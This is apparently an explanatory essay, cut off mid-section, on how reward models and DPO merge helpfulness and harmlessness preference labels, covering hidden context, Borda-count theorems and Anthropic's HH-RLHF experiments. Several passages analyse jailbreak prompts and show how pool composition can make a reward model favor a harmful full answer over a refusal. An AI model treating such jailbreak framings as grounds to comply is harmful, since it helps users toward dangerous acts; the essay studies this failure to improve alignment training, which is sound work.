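# What a strong model learns when one weak labeler's preferences mix helpfulness and harmlessness

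## What does one preference label hide when it covers both helpfulness and harmlessness?

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on judgments of their answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a labeler preferred. The labeler may be a person or another language model. Developers mostly want responses to be helpful and harmless. A helpful response does what the user asked and does it well. A harmless response does not assist with something dangerous or illegal and does not insult anyone. A good response is usually both, but on some prompts the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. The label then shows which response the labeler preferred, but not whether the labeler chose it for its helpfulness or its harmlessness.

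*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses as a test case a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Suppose reply A contains the article. Reply B is a refusal, on the grounds that removing a road sign is illegal and could cause a crash, with an offer to explain how to get the local road authority to move one. Suppose also that the labeler records "A is better".

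Several kinds of labeler could have preferred the list of tools to the refusal. One judged only which reply did what the user wanted. Another considered the harm and thought it small, because anyone in a hardware shop could work out the answer. A third looked only for harm, saw none in a list of tools, and found the refusal preachy. All three would give the same label. The difference between them matters here because the two responses are a conflict pair, meaning that helpfulness and harmlessness rank them in opposite orders, at least for anyone who takes the danger to traffic seriously. If the choice had been between a rude, wrong answer and a polite, correct one, both objectives would have given the same label.

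### From labels to scores

A reward model turns labels into numbers. It is a neural network, often a language model with its output layer replaced, that reads a prompt and a response and returns one score. Its training normally rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The chance that the labeler prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores r(a) and r(b):

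P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring responses.

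Under this formula, disagreement among labels implies that two responses are close in quality. If labels on the stop-sign pair split 60 to 40 in favor of A, and no other comparisons affect the result, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is nearly a tie. That is accurate if the labeler finds the replies about equally good, but not if the labeler is certain that A is more helpful, equally certain that B is more harmless, and judges sometimes by helpfulness and sometimes by harmlessness.

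The labeler may also be less capable than the model it trains. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies this case as an analogy for humans supervising systems smarter than themselves. A small model, the weak labeler, trains on correct labels and then labels new examples. A larger model, the strong student, trains on those labels. A second copy of the larger model trains on correct labels and serves as the ceiling. The paper measures the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over the weak labeler divided by the ceiling's gain over the weak labeler. If the labeler is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 recovered roughly half the gap. It recovered much less on reward modeling.

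The ceiling is defined only if a correct label exists. The stop-sign pair has no correct label until someone decides how much harm to accept for a given amount of help, and using a more capable student doesn't settle that tradeoff.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input. It can include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or a lapse of attention. When one label covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, the hidden context is the objective the labeler was using.

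Formally, they replace the usual utility u(a), which depends only on the response, with u(a,z), where z stands for whatever the reward model cannot see. For a given z the labeler picks the response with the higher utility. Write O(a,b,z) for the outcome: 1 if u(a,z) is larger than u(b,z), 0 if it is smaller, and 1/2 if they tie. Nobody records z, so the labels reveal only an average over it:

p(a,b) = E_z[O(a,b,z)].

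With two objectives, z has two values. Let w, the helpfulness share, be the fraction of comparisons in which the labeler judges by helpfulness. Then

p(a,b) = w · O(a,b,helpfulness) + (1 − w) · O(a,b,harmlessness).

For the stop-sign pair, the first outcome is 1 and the second is 0, so p(A,B) = w. When one response wins on both objectives, p is 1 regardless of w.

On every conflict pair, the more helpful response wins with probability exactly w, however severe the harm. If the request involved a nerve agent instead of a stop sign, a labeler with w = 0.6 would still pick the full answer 60% of the time. The formula depends only on which of two utilities is larger, so the labels don't show how large the harm is. The reward model must fit these probabilities with one score per response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in the idealised case, it ranks responses by their Borda count, the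 average probability of being preferred to the other candidates.

Whether a labeler treats requests involving a stop sign and a nerve agent alike depends on how it mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, though it seems unlikely that a real labeler would.

### Three ways for one labeler to blend

The simplest is a fixed weighting. The labeler gives each response a helpfulness value H and a harmlessness value S, and always prefers the higher total

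u(a) = v · H(a) + (1 − v) · S(a).

The weight v sets how much helpfulness counts against harmlessness within every comparison, whereas w counts comparisons. Suppose v = 0.6 and replies are scored out of ten. Reply A has H = 8 and S = 4, and reply B has H = 3 and S = 9. A totals 6.4 and B totals 5.4, so A wins. In the nerve agent case, A's harmlessness drops to 0 and the other scores stay the same, so A totals 4.8 and loses. This labeler responds to the severity of the harm, as one would hope.

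These labels don't depend on a hidden variable. The total is a single number per response, which is what a reward model learns. If the labeler's slips follow the Bradley-Terry formula, enough comparisons recover the differences in u, but if the labeler never slips, they recover only the order of the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random slips as hidden context, but they prove that noise with the same distribution for every response leaves the ranking intact under mild conditions. The labels do not reveal H and S separately, so a developer who later wants a different v cannot simply re-weight the score.

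*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also single labels that weigh one against the other. Labelers asked to make this trade-off may not weigh the two consistently. In the annotation work for *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, but 61.65% of the time when one label had to cover both. The lower agreement could arise because different people weigh the two differently, or because each person's own weighting varies. Agreement rates between people cannot distinguish these explanations, and only the second matters for a single labeler.

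A labeler can also switch, judging one comparison by helpfulness and the next by harmlessness. The formula with w describes this case. A person might switch after a run of offensive responses makes them more alert to harm, and a language model might switch because it samples a different line of reasoning each time. *Constitutional AI* (2022) builds in a related kind of switching. A language model replaces people as the source of harmlessness labels, and it judges each comparison by one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. The labeler's standard therefore changes from label to label, but it never switches to helpfulness because all 16 principles concern harmlessness.

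Finally, the prompt may determine which objective applies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes collecting data this way. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, which marked the other one as more harmless. When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on the combined data, the models scored replies by the objective that matched the type of prompt, even though the data didn't record the objective. Because the prompt revealed it, the researchers had to relabel half the data with the opposite objective before they could study hidden context.

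A reward model can do this because the Bradley-Terry formula only compares responses to the same prompt. Its score can follow harmlessness on questions about weapons and helpfulness on questions about cooking, and still be a consistent function of prompt and response. In the notation above, w becomes w(x), a function of the prompt x. Where w(x) is close to 0 or 1, the label hides nothing. Where it is 0.6, the labeler is again switching between helpfulness and harmlessness on the same prompt. Jailbreak prompts, written to make a model give a harmful answer it would normally refuse, seem likely to land in that middle range because they disguise a harmful request as a harmless one. The stop-sign request does this by asking for an encyclopedia article.

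### Asking the same question twice

Showing a labeler the same conflict pair twice, with no memory of the first time, can distinguish a switching labeler from one with a fixed weighting. The switching labeler contradicts itself when it judges by helpfulness one time and harmlessness the other. This happens with probability 2w(1 − w), or 48% at w = 0.6.

| Helpfulness share w | Labels that go against the majority verdict | Repeated pairs with contradictory labels |
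|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% |

The calculation assumes that the labeler picks its objective independently each time and makes no other errors. The contradiction rate is the same for w and 1 − w, so identifying the dominant objective requires measuring the share of conflict pairs on which the more helpful response wins.

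A labeler with a fixed weighting and Bradley-Terry noise also contradicts itself, but less often as the gap between the two responses' total scores grows. The rate is 50% at a gap of 0, 39% at 1, 21% at 2 and 9% at 3. At a gap of 0.41 it is 48%, the same as for a switching labeler at w = 0.6, so the rate on a single pair can't distinguish the two kinds of labeler.

Choosing pairs that differ sharply on both objectives isn't enough to distinguish a labeler with a fixed weighting from one that switches between objectives. Under a fixed weighting, a large advantage in helpfulness can cancel a large advantage in harmlessness and leave a near tie. A better design keeps the prompt and the full answer's useful content the same and varies only how harmful the answer is. For example, one version could add a safety warning and another could suggest picking a busy junction. A labeler with a fixed weighting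 stops choosing the full answer as it becomes more harmful, and contradicts itself mostly near the point where it values the two answers equally, while a switching labeler keeps choosing the full answer 60% of the time. This design follows from the arithmetic, but none of the studies discussed here ran it.

There is evidence that a labeler with one criterion is consistent except near ties. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked six small language models which of two school texts was easier to understand, then asked again with the order reversed. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter, and Gemma-3-12B on 57% and 96%. A labeler switching between criteria at w = 0.6 would keep its verdict on 52% of conflict pairs at any distance.

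However, a weak labeler can fail the repetition test for reasons unrelated to its objectives. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 9% of close pairs and 46% of distant ones, and whenever its two verdicts disagreed, it had picked the response that came first both times. Pairs where one response is both more helpful and less harmful can help distinguish this bias from switching between objectives, because a labeler that switches gives consistent verdicts on those pairs and a labeler that favors the first response does not.

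Flip rates published for other purposes need the same care. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge 29 comparisons 50 times each and found a mean flip rate of 13.6%. That rate is the share of verdicts against the majority, as in the middle column of the table, where a switching labeler at w = 0.6 would show 40%. Rates varied widely across questions. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20% for each. A labeler that is steady on most pairs and split on a few conflict pairs could produce this pattern. Near ties and a preference for the first slot could explain it equally well, because Yagubyan chose responses that were close in quality and shuffled their order between trials.

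Yagubyan also found that verdicts were steadier with deterministic decoding, in which the model always gives its most probable output. Anyone running the repetition test on a language model should avoid that setting, because a model that favors one verdict 60 to 40 would return it nearly every time, and the labels would not show the split.

### Do single models hold several orderings?

Switching can also be detected by comparing three responses. In the stop-sign example, a third reply, A′, could be a sloppier version of A without its safety warning. Helpfulness ranks the replies A, A′, B, and harmlessness ranks them B, A, A′. At w = 0.6, A always beats A′, and A and A′ each beat B 60% of the time. No Bradley-Terry model can produce these probabilities, because if A always beats A′ and A′ beats B more often than not, A should beat B at least as reliably as it beats A′. This rule, called strong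 stochastic transitivity, holds for any model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) used this rule to test whether one language model can behave as though it held several rankings at once. It tested seven open-weight models on four tasks of 50 items each: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine experiment), which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model judged every pair many times, under four wordings of the instructions and in both orders. None of the tasks set helpfulness against harmlessness.

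They first measured how badly each model violated strong stochastic transitivity and compared the result with data simulated from the best-fitting single ranking, without assuming a particular form of noise. In nearly all cases, the violations exceeded what one noisy ranking would produce, and the excess remained when they analysed each wording and each order separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

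They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings, in which a ranking is drawn at random for each comparison and then used to draw the winner. This models the switching labeler without fixing the number of criteria in advance. They summarised each fit by an effective number of rankings, which is 1 when a single ranking accounts for all the comparisons. A clean 60/40 switch between two objectives would give 1.96. On the moral dilemmas, six of the seven models scored between 1.9 and 4.9, and Gemma 4 31B scored 1.00. On jokes, five of the seven exceeded 1.

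The evidence for multiple rankings is decent, but less consistent than those counts suggest. When Chawla and colleagues held out whole pairs and predicted them, the mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The gain was small or absent on jokes and city populations, even though the fits had found several rankings for more than half the models there. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas but still violated strong stochastic transitivity more than noise allowed, so something other than a mixture must cause part of the inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across items could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent check on what the rankings represent.

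Some of these rankings clearly do not represent values. On city populations, where there is a right answer, four of the seven models needed more than two rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings, nearly level with New York, and 41st in its dominant one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and a weak labeler is especially prone to it. Its labels on the stop-sign pair might split because it alternates between helpfulness and harmlessness, or because it always judges by harmlessness but alternates between two views of how dangerous the article is. The split looks the same either way. Repeating the pair with the objective named in the question would distinguish the two cases, because only a confused labeler would keep contradicting itself.

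## How does a reward model merge the two objectives into one score?

If a labeler's verdicts on a conflict pair split 60 to 40, the reward model still has to give each of the two replies a single number. According to Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues, those numbers put the responses in the order of their Borda counts. For a pool of n candidate responses to one prompt, the Borda count of response a is

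BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b p(a,b),

where the sum includes a itself, as a tie worth 1/2. A response that beats nearly everything has a count near 1, and one that loses to nearly everything has a count near 0.

The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it, and the highest total wins. A single labeler who switches between helpfulness and harmlessness is equivalent to two voters, one for each objective. The helpfulness voter has a share w of the votes, and the harmlessness voter has the rest.

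The theorem assumes unlimited labels, so training has the true p(a,b) for every pair instead of a handful of labels, and every pair comes up equally often. It also assumes that training can change each response's score without changing any other, which a neural network can't do because it computes all its scores from shared weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, (λ/2) · Σ r(a)², because without it a best fit may not exist. For example, if the labeler always prefers one reply to all the others, widening the gap between its score and theirs always improves the fit, so the gap grows without limit.

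### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Take one pair of responses, a and c. The training loss on it is

−p(a,c) · log σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(c,a) · log σ(r(c) − r(a)),

and the derivative with respect to r(a) is σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a,c), the predicted chance that a wins minus the true chance. Adding these up over all the pairs that contain a and setting the total to zero gives the first-order condition. Leaving the penalty aside for a moment, it reads

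Σ_{c≠a} σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_{c≠a} p(a,c), for every response a.

The loss is convex, so scores that meet this condition are the best fit. With these scores, each response's predicted number of wins equals its true number, but the prediction for any individual pair can still be wrong.

Adding 1/2 to both sides for the comparison of a with itself, then dividing by n, makes the right side BC(a) and the left side f(r(a)), where f(t) = (1/n) · Σ_c σ(t − r(c)). Since f is the same for every response and increases with t, one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Restoring the penalty adds (λ/n) · t to f, which also increases with t, so the result still holds. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it by contradiction. The shorter proof given here is from Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that traces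 the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on calculating tournament results.

If every player in a tournament meets every other player equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks them by number of wins. Beating a strong opponent counts no more than beating a weak one, because everyone faced the same opponents.

Equal exposure gives every response the same f. If some pairs come up far more often than others in an arbitrary pattern, each response has its own f and the argument fails. But the argument still holds in the common case where some responses turn up more than others because both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. Halpern and colleagues prove that the scores then follow a weighted Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating a random draw from that distribution.

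### Three replies to a jailbreak prompt

Suppose the pool for a jailbreak prompt holds three replies. J is the full harmful answer, R is a refusal that offers a useful alternative, and B is a blunt refusal. Helpfulness ranks them J, R, B. Harmlessness ranks them R, B, J. A labeler with helpfulness share w prefers J to R with probability w and J to B with probability w, and always prefers R to B. The Borda counts are

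J: (0.5 + 2w)/3
R: (2.5 − w)/3
B: (1.5 − w)/3.

The reward model scores J above R only when 3w exceeds 2, which means w must be above 2/3. In a direct vote between J and R, J would win once w passed 1/2, and roughly the same happens if a developer collects several labels per pair and trains on the majority label. When w is between 1/2 and 2/3, the labeler picks J over each of the other replies more often than not, but the reward model still ranks R first.

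This happens because R gets more wins against B than J does. R beats B whichever objective the labeler is using, while J beats B only when the labeler is using helpfulness.

Solving the first-order condition at w = 0.6, without the penalty, puts R's score about 0.31 above J's and J's about 1.24 above B's.

| Pair | True chance | Chance implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| J preferred to R | 60% | 42% |
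| J preferred to B | 60% | 78% |
| R preferred to B | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are far off, and the one for J and R is on the wrong side of 50%. But the total expected wins are the same in both columns, with 1.2 for J and 1.4 for R.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a small reward gap into a large change in the odds. In the standard set-up, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, the ideal trained chatbot gives a response its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), up to a common factor, where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favors higher reward. With β = 10, a gap of 0.31 multiplies the odds of R against J by about 21. A similar gap in the other direction would favor the harmful answer just as strongly.

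As w rises from 0 to 1, the ranking in this example changes twice. Below 1/3 it is R, B, J, the harmlessness order. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it is R, J, B, which matches neither objective. Above 2/3 it is J, R, B, the helpfulness order, and the harmlessness labels no longer affect the ranking. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) proves more generally that once one hidden context supplies a large enough share of the labels, the learned ranking is identical to that context's own. The paper's bound on that share is exactly 2/3 for the three replies here, but it is a worst-case bound and weakens quickly as the pool grows. For a pool of ten in which at least one conflict pair is adjacent in the dominant order, it guarantees an identical ranking only when the dominant context supplies more than 90% of the labels.

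R's count exceeds B's by 1/3 at every w. Lin and Brown prove more generally that if every hidden context ranks one response above another, the Borda count does too. Voting theorists call this property unanimity. So in the idealised case, the blend can change the order only on conflict pairs.

For this reason, severe harms can stop being a problem if the labeler ranks them last even when judging helpfulness. If it does this with a nerve agent recipe, for example, J and R are no longer a conflict pair, and R wins at every w. Lin and Brown study crowds of this type, in which users want different things but share a penalty for unsafe behavior that outweighs everything else. In simulated robot tasks where the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others, their learned reward scored safe runs above unsafe ones, though it overrated the runs that the majority favored. This protection is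 absent if the labeler ignores harm when judging helpfulness.

### The threshold depends on the pool

The 2/3 is a property of these three replies. Under a single objective with no ties, a response beats exactly the candidates ranked below it. If J is g places above R, it beats g more candidates than R does, counting each response's tie with itself. Let g_help be the number of places from R up to J under helpfulness, and g_harm the number of places from J up to R under harmlessness. Averaging over the two objectives gives

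BC(J) − BC(R) = [w · g_help − (1 − w) · g_harm] / n,

so J outscores R when

w > g_harm / (g_help + g_harm).

With J, R and B, g_help is 1 and g_harm is 2, which gives 2/3. Other replies can now join the pool.

| Pool | g_help | g_harm | J outscores R when w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| J, R, B | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| plus a partly compliant answer, between J and R in both orders | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| plus another refusal, less helpful than B, and between B and J on harmlessness | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
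| plus two botched harmful answers, between J and R on helpfulness, and more harmful than J | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |

J, R, the labeler and w are the same in every row of this table. The last row is the most troubling because the botched answers raise J's score relative to R's, even though they are worse than J under both objectives. Under helpfulness J beats them and R doesn't, while under harmlessness both J and R beat them. A labeler with w = 0.6 would produce a reward model that favors the refusal in the original pool and the harmful answer in the last row's pool.

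Developers usually fill the pool by sampling from a language model. The threshold is high if the model refuses most jailbreak prompts, because most of the pool is then refusals, and low if the model tends to comply clumsily. If the arithmetic carries over to real training, the reward model will be most lenient on the prompts where the chatbot already complies.

 

The scores depend on how often each reply appears as well as on which replies are included. In the weighted version of the theorem, if blunt refusals make up a share q of the sampled replies and the rest are J or R, the threshold is (1 + q)/2. It is 0.55 when one reply in ten is a blunt refusal and 0.80 when six in ten are. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, because their samples cluster around a few answers in many wordings. The developer's sampling and filtering affect the number of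 near-copies, and therefore the scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem, although it uses no separate reward model. It adjusts the chatbot's own probabilities to fit the preference labels, and a response's implied score is a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed its probability. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that with unlimited data these implied scores follow the same weighted Borda count. It gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, y1, y2 and y3. One type values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so y2 is best on average. When y3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, DPO ranks y2 above y1, but at 4% it ranks y1 above y2. More data would not prevent this reversal. The example relies on a near tie, because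 y2 beats y1 in only about 50.2% of direct comparisons. Reversing a pair with a clear winner would take a bigger change in the pool of responses.

### Severity drops out

Because the labels don't show how large a harm is, the score can't reflect it either, and Proposition 3.5 of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows what takes its place. Write F_z(a) for the percentile rank of response a within the pool under objective z, which is the fraction of the pool it beats, with ties counting half. Then

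BC(a) = w · F_help(a) + (1 − w) · F_harm(a).

Expected utility averages the labeler's actual valuations of a response rather than its percentile ranks. With percentile ranks, ranking last lowers a response's score by the same amount whether it is slightly or catastrophically worse than the next one.

Suppose J scores 8 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, as the stop-sign article did, and R scores 3 and 9. J then has the higher expected utility when w exceeds 0.50. That threshold rises to 0.64 if J's harmlessness falls to 0, and to 0.96 if the scale allows negative scores and J gets −100. The Borda threshold in the three-reply pool is 0.67 in all three cases. By the labeler's own valuations, a reward model trained on its preferences is therefore too cautious about the stop sign and far too lax about the catastrophe. At w = 0.9 and a harmlessness of −100, J has an expected utility of −2.8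 and R has 3.6, but the reward model scores J higher.

A response's expected utility to a switching labeler with share w equals its total for a labeler with a fixed weighting v = w. But a reward model trained on the switching labeler's labels ranks responses by Borda count, not by these totals.

Proposition 3.3 shows that a reward model can misrank options by expected utility even when most labels agree with expected utility on every pair. In the counterexample, option a is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, option b is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 1 otherwise, and option c is always worth 2. Their expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. The values of a and b are drawn together, so that whenever b is worth 1, a is worth 0. Option a beats b 60% of the time and c 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time, so the majority agrees with expected utility on every pair. Yet the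 Borda counts are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c, so the reward model puts b first. It does so because b beats c more often than a does, just as the wins over B made the difference for R.

The three replies are an example of the same thing. Suppose B scores 1 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness, and J and R keep their stop-sign scores. At w = 0.6, the expected utilities are 6.4 for R, 5.4 for J and 3.8 for B. The majority of labels agrees with that order on every pair, and the reward model ranks R above J.

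Theorem 3.2 gives a condition under which Borda count and expected utility agree. Each response's utility can be written as its average plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. If the deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses, and small differences between them are possible, the learned order matches the order by expected utility. The proof compares two responses with different averages. The one with the higher average wins their direct comparison more than half the time. It also beats any third response at least as often as the other does, because its deviation has the same distribution and its average is higher. Its Borda count is therefore higher.

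That fits a labeler who misjudges every reply a little reasonably well, but it poorly describes one who switches objectives. At w = 0.6, the deviation for J is +1.6 when the labeler judges by helpfulness and −2.4 when it judges by harmlessness. For R, it is −2.4 and +3.6. The two distributions differ, and the deviations aren't independent, because whichever objective raises J lowers R.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

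No training method can recover expected utility from these labels in every case (Theorem 3.4). Suppose refusing is worth 0 under both objectives, and the labeler judges by each objective half the time. If the full answer is worth 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, its average is 1, so answering is better than refusing. If it is worth 1 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, its average is −1, so refusing is better. In both cases, half the labels favor the answer and half favor the refusal, so any procedure that turns labels into scores must give the same result for both and be wrong in one.

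The theorem assumes a labeler who never makes mistakes. A noisy labeler's choices reveal some information about magnitudes, since Bradley-Terry mistakes are more common when two valuations are close. They reveal very little when the valuations differ a lot. With the stop-sign numbers, w = 0.6 and Bradley-Terry noise under each objective, J wins 59.9% of comparisons with R. Lowering J's harmlessness from 4 to 0 reduces that to 59.6%, and it is still 59.6% at −100. Shirali and colleagues prove that the impossibility extends to every continuous noise model as long as the labels are anonymous, meaning that there is no record of who or what produced each one.

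Halpern and colleagues bound how far the Borda winner's average valuation can fall below the best achievable average. They assume that valuations lie between 0 and 1 and that labelers' slips follow the Bradley-Terry formula with sharpness η, where a higher η means fewer slips. In the worst case, the ratio of the best average to the Borda winner's grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². So a more reliable labeler makes the worst case worse, which fits with slips being the only source of information about how strong a preference is.

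Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a related result with unlimited, noiseless comparisons and a labeler who has one consistent utility. Here the limitation comes from the model, which cannot distinguish all the queries it receives and so cannot always choose the right strategy for each. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some objective on which the trained model falls short of the best attainable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of available strategies. They expect this to affect mostly reasoning habits such as backtracking, and suggest that safety training may escape it. That is some reassurance about consistent labelers, but it doesn't extend to a labeler who switches objectives, for whom the counterexample in Theorem 3.4 needs only two replies.

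### The case for Borda

Ignoring how strong preferences are can harm a minority, but a developer should sometimes want it. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant for college applicants that learns from customers who mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The information mildly inconveniences the majority and matters enormously to the minority, but a Borda ranking places it low. The researchers also point out that giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

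The same applies to one labeler with two objectives. Suppose that, when judging by harmlessness, it assigns −100 to a recipe for rum cake because of the alcohol. Under expected utility, that score would outweigh almost any amount of helpfulness, whereas under Borda, harmlessness can lower a response's score by at most its share of the votes, 1 − w. A weak labeler may well judge which of two things is worse more reliably than it judges how bad each one is, and if so, a rule that uses only the order has an advantage. Unlike expected utility, Borda also doesn't require anyone to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth.

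Like Borda, some other voting rules award a fixed number of points for each rank. A developer worried about harm might want one that adds an extra penalty for coming last under either objective. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that all rules of this kind need whole rankings, except Borda and its rescalings, which can work from pairwise win rates alone.

Voting theorists also credit Borda with favoring compromises. Halpern and colleagues write that it rewards responses that are acceptable against many alternatives, and they mention the standard complaint that this benefits bland responses. On jailbreak prompts, the partly compliant answer could benefit in this way. If the labeler considers it less harmful than the blunt refusal B, it comes second under both objectives and has the highest Borda count of the four replies when w is between 1/2 and 2/3. If the labeler considers it more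 harmful than B, it never has the highest count.

Shirali and colleagues describe a less welcome compromise, in which one group of users strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count, although long and short ones have higher average value. The compromise can also lose. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, one strategy comes second on all three queries and has the highest total utility, but a rival that comes first on two queries and last on the third has a higher Borda count. Similarly, at w = 2/3, a full harmful answer that is first on helpfulness and last on harmlessness would beat a reply that is second on both.

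### Sparse labels and shared weights

Real training departs from the idealised case in every respect, so how far the theorem applies is partly an empirical question. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a small synthetic test in which the options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 has a utility equal to its number, while an option above 0.8 has a utility of either twice its number or zero, with equal chance. Expected utility therefore rises steadily across the whole range. The Borda count, as defined above, climbs to about 0.9 for options just below 0.8 and then drops to about 0.45, because options above 0.8 come last half the time. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and diverged from expected utility. This supports the theorem in a setting built to match it, with one-dimensional options and a hidden variable that takes two equally likely values.

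If a reward model can score each response independently, it will preserve any preference that all annotators share, but a model that scores responses with shared weights may not. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem for reward models that apply a linear scoring layer to fixed features of each response. For a broad family of training losses that includes Bradley-Terry, such a model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once. If the features that distinguish the two responses matter little in the other comparisons, the weights that best fit those comparisons can rank the pair wrongly. Later work extends the result to richer models. These are existence results, so they don't establish how often a trained reward model misranks a unanimous pair. They do mean that, with shared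 weights, training on blended labels can reverse the ranking of a pair even when helpfulness and harmlessness agree on it.

In the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, each conversation has only two candidate replies and one label. A pool of two has g_help = g_harm = 1, so the threshold is 1/2 and Borda is the same as majority rule, but one label isn't enough to find a majority. Any influence of third replies, such as the wins over B that put R ahead of J, must come from other prompts, through a network that treats similar replies to similar requests as the same candidate. The effective pool is therefore the set of replies the network groups together, and a larger model may group them differently from a smaller one.

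## What happened when helpfulness and harmlessness labels were mixed in an experiment?

The closest thing to a test of the theory on real conversations uses HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic built in 2022. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, reports that it had been cited more than 1,000 times and used to train more than 200 models, but questions how much the dataset makes models more harmless.

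The helpfulness part of the dataset is mostly innocent requests, and the harmlessness part is mostly provocations, so a reward model trained on both can usually infer from the prompt which objective applies.

### Larger models coped better with the original data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Each model trained on 42,000 comparisons, and the harmlessness share varied across models from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained on only one objective did far worse than chance on the other. For example, a model trained only on helpfulness tended to prefer the more harmful of two replies to a provocation. Models trained on a mix did well on both objectives, and the exact proportions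 mattered less for larger models.

The researchers also kept all the data and gave each harmlessness comparison more weight in the training loss. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 cut helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

Anthropic's researchers suggested that large reward models may first classify the prompt and then score the replies by the objective that goes with it, rather than resolve the conflict between the two objectives. Another experiment in the same paper makes this plausible. The researchers measured how far each prompt lay from the helpfulness data in a model's internal activations. In the 52-billion-parameter model, a random prompt from the harmlessness part lay further away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, even though the method had seen no harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, the figure was 94%. Larger models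 separated the prompts better.

The results therefore show that large models sort prompts well. They provide much less evidence about prompts whose labels conflict, as may happen with jailbreak prompts.

### Relabeling half the comparisons

To hide which objective each label was based on, Siththaranjan and colleagues in 2023 had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, relabel a random half of the comparisons using the objective the crowdworkers had not used. Replies to an innocent request might now be judged on harmlessness, and replies to a request for help with a robbery might be judged on helpfulness. The share of labels based on helpfulness is therefore about 0.5 for both kinds of prompt.

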